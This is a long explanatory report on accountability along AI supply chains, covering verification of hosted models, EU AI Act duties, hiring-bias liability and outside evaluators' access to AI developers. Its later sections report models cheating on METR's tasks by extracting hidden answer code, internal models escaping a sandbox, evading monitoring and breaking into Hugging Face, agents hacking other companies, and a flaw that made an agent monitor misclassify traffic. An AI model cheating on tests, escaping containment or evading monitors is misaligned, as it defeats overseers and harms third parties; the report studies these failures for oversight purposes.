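| Method | Whom the customer still has to trust | Who offers it in late 2026 |
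|---|---|---|
| Rerunning requests | The auditor who holds the weights, and the random choice of requests | Anyone can do it for an open-weight model if the host keeps the necessary records; for a closed model, the developer has to admit an auditor |
| Attested hardware | The chip's manufacturer, and whoever confirms the published code | Nvidia sells suitable chips, and each host decides whether to use the feature |
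| Cryptographic proof | The proof software, its mathematical assumptions, and whoever confirms the commitment | MoonMath.ai publishes Sable free of charge; Anthropic has demonstrated FlashProve on a Meta model; a company called Attestable reports proving 53 tokens a second with Google's Gemma 4 31B |

Most of these are tools that a host could adopt but that do not yet give customers a guarantee. Solberg wrote in November 2026 that someone who sends a prompt to a hosted model gets back only text. Hosts have little reason to pay for proofs unless customers or regulators demand them, and a developer that wants to change its filters or serving software freely may not want to commit to an exact configuration.

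A commitment or attestation also identifies a set of weights without showing that they are safe or accurate. It becomes more useful if an outside evaluator records the same code while testing the model, because the screening firm could then check that the model answering its requests is the one the evaluator tested. None of the nine developers on Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard made this check possible. The firm would still need separate evidence about any system prompt or filter that the proof did not cover.

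## The law assigns duties to developers and to those who build on their models, from 2025

The screening firm knows whom its tool rejected, but only the developer can inspect the model. Legislators can assign legal duties for the tool to either company or divide them between the two. The European Union began by making one company responsible but ended up dividing the duties.

### How the AI Act came to cover models

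The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by purpose, so software for screening job applicants counted as high-risk and a spam filter did not. Most duties fell on the provider, the company that put a system on the market for a given use. The provider had to manage the system's risks, check the training data, document how the system worked and show that it met the rules. That made sense for a hiring tool whose seller had trained the model inside it.

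A general-purpose model has no particular use until a customer writes a prompt. Under the draft AI Act, a firm that built a hiring tool on GPT-3 would have been the provider and would have been responsible for training data it had never seen, while OpenAI would have had almost no duties to that firm. EU governments proposed rules for general-purpose AI in December 2022, and the European Parliament proposed its own in June 2023. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, and the duties in that chapter began to apply on 2 August 2025.

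The Act uses "provider" for both the developer of a model and the company that sells a finished AI system or starts using one under its own name (a system provider). An organisation that uses a system in its work is a "deployer". The screening firm built its tool for its own recruiters, so it is both a system provider and a deployer.

### What a developer has to hand over

The legal text in the European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to write two sets of documents. The fuller set covers training, testing and evaluation results, and developers must provide it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose models. The other set is for companies that build on the model. It must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties. Developers must also have a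 copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the customers' set. It leaves out several things that the screening firm would want.

| What the firm might want to know | What the list requires |
|---|---|
| What the model is for | Its intended tasks, the systems it can go into and the acceptable use policy |
| How large it is | The architecture and the number of parameters |
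| What the developer trained it on | The type and origin of the data and how the developer selected it, "where applicable" |
| Error rates for different groups of people | Nothing specific |
| Which snapshot the developer tested | Nothing specific |
| Filters, system prompts and numerical precision | Nothing specific |
| Notice before a change | Nothing specific, though the developer must keep the documents up to date |

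The information developers must share surprisingly includes a model's number of parameters, which OpenAI declined to publish for GPT-4. A European business that builds on a model can now expect to receive this number from the developer. However, the duty is subject to the protection of trade secrets, so a developer could still dispute what it has to reveal.

The gaps at the bottom of the table matter more to the firm. Abraham and Bucknall observe that current rules apply mainly to a model's weights, while many changes to a hosted service are to the software around the weights. They also complain that governance frameworks use the terms "material" and "substantial" changes without defining them.

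Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare either set of documents, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July, a licence does not qualify for the exemption if it bans commercial use or requires companies with many users to ask for separate permission. A model that its developer offers only through a paid hosting service does not qualify either.

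The guidelines also say that a developer places a model on the EU market when it first offers it there through an API, wherever the developer is based. A model that only the developer's staff can use may also count as placed on the market if they need it to provide a service to others or if its use affects people's rights. The Act may therefore cover the strongest unreleased models.

### When fine-tuning makes a customer a developer

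Under the Commission's test, a customer that fine-tunes a model becomes the developer of the new version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, this means the customer used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

Almost nobody will reach that threshold by accident. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data, and a customer who fine-tunes a whole model trains as many weights as the developer did. If the developer used 15 trillion tokens, the customer would need about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. The screening firm's 20,000 applications, at 1,500 tokens each, total 30 million tokens, so the firm would have to train on the full set more than 160,000 times.

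If the customer cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. A customer that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes, but if the original model posed systemic risk, the customer must also assess and reduce that risk. For fine-tuning through an API, the Commission suggests that control of the weights may help determine who made the modification. Under that criterion, it would often be the host.

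Computation is convenient to measure, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. As Casper and colleagues noted, training a model on a few harmful examples can undo its safety training, and this takes far less computation than the threshold of a third of the original. The Commission could still call such a change significant, because the threshold is only indicative. It admits that few modifications meet the threshold now and says it may revise its approach.

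### When a prompt makes a customer a system provider

The screening firm takes on heavier duties without changing the model's weights because, under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes nearly the same case, in which a company sends a job description and a batch of CVs through an API with a prepared prompt and gets back a ranked shortlist. The change of purpose is enough to make the company a system provider.

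Less deliberate uses are harder to classify. Schnurr also imagines a company that gives every employee a general assistant, which the human resources staff then use to summarise CVs and compare candidates. Counting that as a change of purpose would make many ordinary users system providers, but not counting it would let a company avoid the duties by never officially calling its assistant a hiring tool. An AI agent might even start screening people as part of a larger task, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

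Changing the model raises a similar problem. Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Switching to a newer model that predicts much better or worse may count as one, depending partly on whether the original assessment anticipated such an update. Schnurr points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice in how broadly they write the original assessment. The screening firm would face this choice each time its host retired a snapshot.

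A firm in this position can ask its suppliers for help under several rules.

| Rule | What the supplier owes | How the supplier may avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | Documentation of the model | Release the model as open source, if it poses no systemic risk |
| Article 25(2) | Technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing | State clearly that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one |
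| Article 25(4) | The information, access and assistance set out in a written agreement | Publish the component as open source, unless it is a general-purpose model |

In July 2026, the EU added the specific items under Article 25(2), which are close to what an auditor of the hiring tool would request. A supplier can avoid having to provide them by clearly ruling out high-risk uses, so this exemption matters a great deal. Article 25(4) has no such exemption, and Schnurr considers it unclear whether a developer that has ruled out high-risk uses may still owe assistance under it. A developer that sells access to a bare model might also argue that it has not supplied an "AI system", in which case only Article 25(4) would help the firm.

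*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a further, practical obstacle. A firm that uses a model through a cloud company has a contract with that company but may have none with the developer. If the screening firm calls GPT-6 Astra through Amazon's Bedrock, it would have to ask Amazon for answers that perhaps only OpenAI has.

### What deployers owe, and from when

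Deployers have lighter duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. They must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

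Deployers must also keep the system logs they control for at least six months. For a hosted model, these might include their prompts and the model's answers, but not the host's record of which filter or machine handled a request.

None of the duties on high-risk hiring tools apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. The rules for uses listed in the Act's Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that employment is one of those uses. For high-risk AI under Annex I, which covers products with their own EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028, according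 to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

Because of the postponement, developers' duties become enforceable sixteen months before those of the firms that build hiring tools on their models. During that time, these firms can ask developers for the Article 53 documents, but they cannot yet use Article 25 to demand access for testing.

### Enforcement against developers

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes private "technical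 compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice, before any use of its formal powers.

Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out ways to meet the duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign in July 2025. The Commission focuses on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it may reduce a signatory's fine in light of commitments it has carried out. A developer that does not sign has to show compliance another way and can expect more requests for information and access.

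The AI Office soon used its new powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered such cases. These cases concern the conduct of developers, so they do not yet show what the rules will do for a customer or a rejected applicant.

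### If the hiring tool rejects one group unfairly

Suppose the screening tool processes 10,000 applications from men and 10,000 from women, and invites 20% of the men and 15% of the women. With samples this large, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% threshold that American regulators have used since 1978 as a rough sign of possible discrimination. These rates don't show what causes the gap, which could be a legitimate difference in qualifications.

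The firm can investigate part of this itself by rerunning stored applications with different first names, deleting lines from its prompt, or sending the same files to another model. If the gap closes when the firm removes an instruction to prefer unbroken careers, the mistake was in its own prompt. If the gap persists under every prompt but disappears with another company's model, the cause is probably the original model or the service around it, but the firm cannot tell which.

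| Possible cause | Who has the evidence | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt penalises career breaks | The firm | The firm, within minutes |
| The model links some names or colleges with weaker candidates | The firm can show the pattern; the developer has the weights and training records | The developer, by retraining; the firm can only work around it or switch models |
| A new filter or routing rule changed the answers | The host; the firm sees only that its results shifted | The host |
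| Recruiters overrule the tool more often for men | The firm | The firm |

EU equal-treatment rules apply to the employer's hiring decision, whatever software the employer used, so liability to the applicant does not follow this table. Once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. The firm would have to do this without being able to inspect the model.

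A job applicant would struggle to claim compensation directly from the developer. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a missed job interview. In 2025, the Commission abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability that would have helped claimants obtain evidence.

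Data protection law may reach further up the supply chain. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplied scores to lenders. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a company that sold applicant scores to employers might be directly answerable to applicants. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people may ask for the procedure and principles a company actually applied to them. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator has to see the material and weigh the competing interests. A firm that used a hosted language model to make a decision could hand over its prompt, but it has no description of the principles the model applied.

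### What an American court has said about vendors

American employment law also applies first to employers, but a federal case in California has extended it to a software supplier. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday instead of the employers after he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its recruitment software. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

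In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the central claim to proceed. She reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to Workday, which could make Workday their agent under anti-discrimination law. Mobley alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, whereas an employer that sorts applicants in a spreadsheet delegates nothing to the spreadsheet's maker.

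The ruling did not decide how the law treats a developer whose model the screening firm uses. If the firm writes the criteria and OpenAI's model applies them, OpenAI could argue that its model is more like the spreadsheet. The firm could reply that the model evaluates the applicants, not the firm's two paragraphs of instructions. The developer also has no dealings with the employer's applicants and may not know that they exist, which makes it an unusual agent.

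In May 2025 the court let Mobley invite other rejected applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that its software was involved in 1.1 billion rejections in the relevant period. The decision shows that when many employers use the same system, their applicants may be able to challenge it together. It is not a finding that anyone suffered discrimination.

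Private cases of this kind have become more important since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination claims that rest on unequal outcomes. California's employment regulations, by contrast, have required employers since October 2025 to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, compared with the EU's six months. But an applicant can't use stored data to test a model that the host has retired.

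### Why responsibility gets lost along the chain

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh described this problem in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023). When several companies contribute to a product, there may be no single company that controls the result, and each can see only a short distance along the supply chain. Cobbe, Veale and Singh call this limit the accountability horizon. The screening firm knows its host and perhaps the developer, but not the companies that supplied training data or labelled examples.

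Hopkins and colleagues express the same idea as a graph. Each model or dataset is a point, and an arrow runs from it to anything built with it. A company may know every component within, say, two steps of its own and still miss a connection further back. For example, it might buy a CV reader and a ranking tool from different vendors without learning that both are built on the same model. It would then treat the two tools' answers as independent.

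The paper also proves a bound on the errors that build up when a company combines its suppliers' explanations. For a straight line of d components, it has the form

final error ≤ K^(d−1) × E + M × (1 + K + … + K^(d−2)),

where E is the error in the explanation at the far end of the chain and K and M are constants that depend on the models. If K = 2 and both E and M are 0.01, the bound is 0.07 for three components and 0.31 for five. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that lawmakers who require explanations should either keep chains short or demand greater accuracy from each supplier as the chain gets longer. The AI Act's documentation rules do neither.

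Another theorem concerns who can repair a fault. Suppose a developer trains a model so that its average output depends very little on applicants' age, and a customer fine-tunes it by giving new weights to the features the model has already learned. Let a be the model's dependence on age before fine-tuning and a′ its dependence afterwards. Let b be the customer's limit on how far the new model may depend on something else, such as years out of work. If r is the list of new weights and ‖r‖ its overall size, then

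A × a′/a ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ B × b.

With A = 1 and B = 100, a customer that leaves the dependence on age unchanged needs b to be at least 0.01. If fine-tuning on old recruiting decisions makes the model five times as dependent on age, b has to be at least 0.05. The customer can undo the developer's restriction, but only by accepting more dependence on years out of work. These numbers are only an illustration, since A and B vary with the model, and real fine-tuning also changes the features. Still, the result is a difficulty for any law that treats the developer's choices and the customer's as separable.

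### Who should carry the duties

The case for putting most duties on developers is that only they can inspect the weights, search the training data and retrain the model. A developer's fix also reaches every customer, whereas a thousand firms that each discover the same bias mostly duplicate one another's work. A developer that loses no money over discrimination in its customers' products also has little financial reason to look for it.

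The case for placing duties on customers is that harm often depends on facts the developer doesn't have. A bias towards unbroken careers may be harmless in a tool that drafts CVs but unlawful in one that ranks them. Schnurr notes that a company with many API customers may find it "difficult, if not impossible" to monitor what all of them do. Schnurr adds that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk uses if their duties to assist are vague or heavy, and that patients could lose useful medical tools as a result.

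Microsoft and Apple are among the companies that supported the series in which Schnurr's papers appeared, though the series disclaims any influence by them. The warning about withdrawal is still a prediction, because the relevant duties don't apply until December 2027. It is plausible for small suppliers but less convincing for the largest developers, which already write detailed documentation and could spread the cost over many customers.

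The screening firm's case supports dividing duties between the firm and the developer, since the firm can find the gap in invitations and the developer can look for a cause in the weights. But this division only works if the two share information, and a supplier can opt out of the EU's most specific duty to do so by adding a sentence to its terms.

### What American rules and contracts add

American states have regulated frontier developers mainly to reduce catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.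 New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents.

These laws give the public and the state some of the information that the EU requires, but they don't entitle a customer to documentation for its own product. They also address disasters far more severe than the harm from a biased hiring tool. In California, that means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. At the federal level, the main commitments are voluntary. For example, six companies promised under the White House Accord to hire outside auditors.

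Bank regulators took almost the opposite approach and made the customer responsible. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to obtain evidence from the vendor of how it had developed and tested its model, to check the model on their own data, and to plan for when the vendor stopped supporting it. Regulators repeated in 2023 guidance that a bank remains responsible for an activity when it uses an outside company to perform it.

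This works best for customers with bargaining power. A large bank can refuse to sign until it has seen the test results. The screening firm pays $600 for 20,000 applications, at three cents a decision, so it will probably have to accept the developer's standard contract.

Such contracts tend to shift the risk back to the customer. In its business terms of November 2023, OpenAI promised that the service would match its documentation, but not that its answers would be correct. It agreed to defend customers against claims that the service infringed intellectual property. For most other losses, it limited its liability to the fees the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, and it required customers to cover claims that arose from their own applications. Under terms like these, a firm that lost a discrimination case could recover at most $600 from the developer, and might owe the developer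 money if the applicant had sued it too.

Contracts could allocate the risk differently. A customer might ask the developer for notice before it changes any filters, access to the retired snapshot if somebody sues, and help diagnosing a suspected bias. The AI Act allows the AI Office to publish model contract terms, which could help small firms without the leverage to negotiate their own. But the terms would be voluntary, so a developer with plenty of other customers could refuse them.

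### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon, a customer with great bargaining power, has treated dependence on a developer as a threat in itself. Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of its systems and those of its contractors.

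On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's continuing ability to influence its models, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

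The worry about dependence is reasonable, because a developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks, change it in an update or withdraw it, and an army that had built its planning around the model would have little time to adjust. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for every customer to comply with an order from the same government. In giving that order, the government relied on the same control that it presents as a danger when Anthropic holds it.

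But every developer that updates or hosts its own models has similar control. The argument would also apply to a competitor that accepted the Pentagon's terms, unless the government could show that Anthropic was more likely to use its influence against a customer. The California ruling concerned the government's motive, so it does not contradict the point about dependence. Officials may have identified a real weakness and still have acted to punish a company for what it said. A customer that only wanted to reduce the weakness could insist on running a fixed copy of the weights on its own machines and approve each update itself. The developer's fixes would then not protect the customer until it had tested and installed them.

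## Outside evaluators move from query accounts to work inside the companies, 2023 to 2026

Few customers have the Pentagon's power to demand a model's weights. Most have to rely on specialists to inspect the model, and for several years those specialists could do little more than send it prompts.

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let a small team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test early versions. The team, which later became an independent organisation called METR, tested whether the model could get money and computers, copy itself and keep running without human help. In preliminary experiments, the model could not. But according to OpenAI's own report on GPT-4's risks, the team had not fine-tuned the model or tested the final version. Either omission could have caused the team to miss an ability.

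Governments then set up their own testers. Britain founded the institute now called AISI in November 2023. In August 2024 its American counterpart signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with both institutes and with private testers, including METR and Apollo Research. It said it had given outside assessors of its o3 model early checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and the candidates for final release.

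Testers could now examine something close to the finished product, but often only briefly. Some outside reviewers got less than a week before release, while others got more than 20 working days. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time with o3 than with an earlier model and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. A rushed test can therefore make a model look less capable than it is. Even a thorough test goes out of date, and UK AISI recommends testing again when a developer adds web search or fine-tuning, or when outside research shows users how to get more out of a model.

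METR did not need an invitation to test the open-weight Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks those assessments "no company involvement", whereas METR assessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with the companies. Anyone can test a hosted model after release, within the host's terms, but only the developer can offer an early version or one without safeguards.

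### Who decided what testers could publish

Developers attached conditions to this access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reprints parts of its contracts with testers, which required them to submit research to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing it. The contract terms were confidential, as were the outputs of any unreleased model and the testers' own work on it. If OpenAI had shelved a model because of what a tester found, the tester would have needed permission to tell anyone.

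OpenAI wrote that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR's experience supports this. In June 2026, METR (2026) published a test of GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI's communications and legal teams approved the text. METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone at OpenAI's request. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the test as robust formal oversight.

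METR used an API to query the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, and a version that returned its raw chain of thought. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

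| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| As success | More than 270 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |

METR considered none of these estimates robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the general trend in AI progress.

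METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents and OpenAI had reported them. If a later model seemed to misbehave much less, METR might worry more, since that model might have learned to escape detection. METR wrote that testers would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether such a model was behaving better or hiding its misbehavior.

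### What a test of the finished model misses

An incident the next month supported this view. Models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. They evaded the company's monitoring and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

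Apollo is mainly concerned with how a company uses a model before selling it. A misaligned model could run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. An evaluator with the same access as an employee could study earlier checkpoints and read records of what the models had done inside the company.

Much of the risk also depends on company procedure, such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model and what staff do after an alarm. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the best example of what an insider can find. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. Changing one software setting made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, which was then much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly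 non-obvious" to someone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. Nobody could have found it through the API, because customers' requests do not pass through that part of the system.

Apollo also points out that models may recognise when they are being tested. An embedded evaluator could use the weights to run steering experiments that a customer cannot, and also examine real work, which the model was less likely to mistake for a test.

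A developer may be unable to prove that its training did not encourage deception without revealing how it trains its models. Apollo Research suggests that an independent party could review the training records and publish only the conclusion. It accepts that developers know their own training far better than an outsider could, but thinks that specialists who visited several companies could build expertise in scheming, meaning covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. This would require many developers to take part.

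Evaluators working inside a company can still lack useful access. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could ask how OpenAI had put together its data and request more complete transcripts, but could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

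### METR's assessment at Anthropic

In its next, much longer assessment, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

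METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain.

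Inside access also allowed METR to compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but still below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more hesitant private version. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

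The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it gave readers little idea of how close to two the figure was. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. An API customer could not have checked this, because a model's answers contain no information about how fast the company is working.

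Readers still have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other developers. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and say which findings depended on redacted information. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

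Anthropic's reason is plausible, because competitors would want to know how it had sped up its research. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Nobody outside the two organisations can check.

### The September pledges and OpenAI's first phase

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work on a developer's premises or within its systems. On 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI set out four areas for assessors to cover and seven principles for their work, one of which gave the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should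 test*).

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by rewards) so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the parties have preliminarily agreed on another assessment, of monitoring |
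| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, their raw chains of thought and selected tests |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI provides the devices and workspace, approves each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

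Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether any restrictions affected its conclusions. The committee receives a complete version. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will examine at least one. Internal use was the risk that Apollo emphasised in September, so inside access matters most for these models, but the public will learn less about them from Transluce than about released models.

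According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's agreement lets it explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo plans two reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a rule that OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

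If an engineer told Apollo that staff often ignore a particular alarm, Apollo could check the records for ignored alarms and publish what it found there. If the records were outside its agreed access and OpenAI declined to confirm the remark, Apollo could report only that a refusal had limited its conclusions, and readers would not know that the refusal concerned an alarm.

These terms are still more open than those in OpenAI's 2025 contracts, which made their own terms confidential. It is harder for a company to present a narrow inspection as a broad one when the evaluator can describe the limits of its access.

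### Whether this is employee-like access

Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, similarly objected that the assessors had narrow assignments, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

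The restriction matters because staff can point out what an evaluator has failed to ask about. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may informally tell an on-site evaluator about concerns they have not raised with management. They are less likely to share these concerns if the evaluator has to involve the company first.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, welcomed the programme and its choice of partners but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

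By early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale told EconoTimes that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

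In its announcement, OpenAI had promised access to "selected" models and checkpoints for the first stage, which allowed it to choose very few. But Apollo had set out to answer questions about training, safety tests and internal use, and it would learn little about the last two from one part of one model's training. Without seeing the full agreement, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI broke its terms or Apollo accepted terms that were too vague.

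### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

OpenAI chose all four organisations and must approve Transluce's staff. Some such control is normal where inspectors see secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that countries must consent to each international nuclear inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets. The power to reject people for being critical would be much more troubling, but Transluce does not list criticism among the grounds for rejection.

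METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and free tokens. Transluce is not taking payment either, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI said in its 2025 statement that it offered to pay all its outside assessors and never made payment depend on the results. Goodfire's position is less clear, but Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well improve OpenAI's models, but its findings go mainly to the people who build those models, so it is more like an adviser than an auditor.

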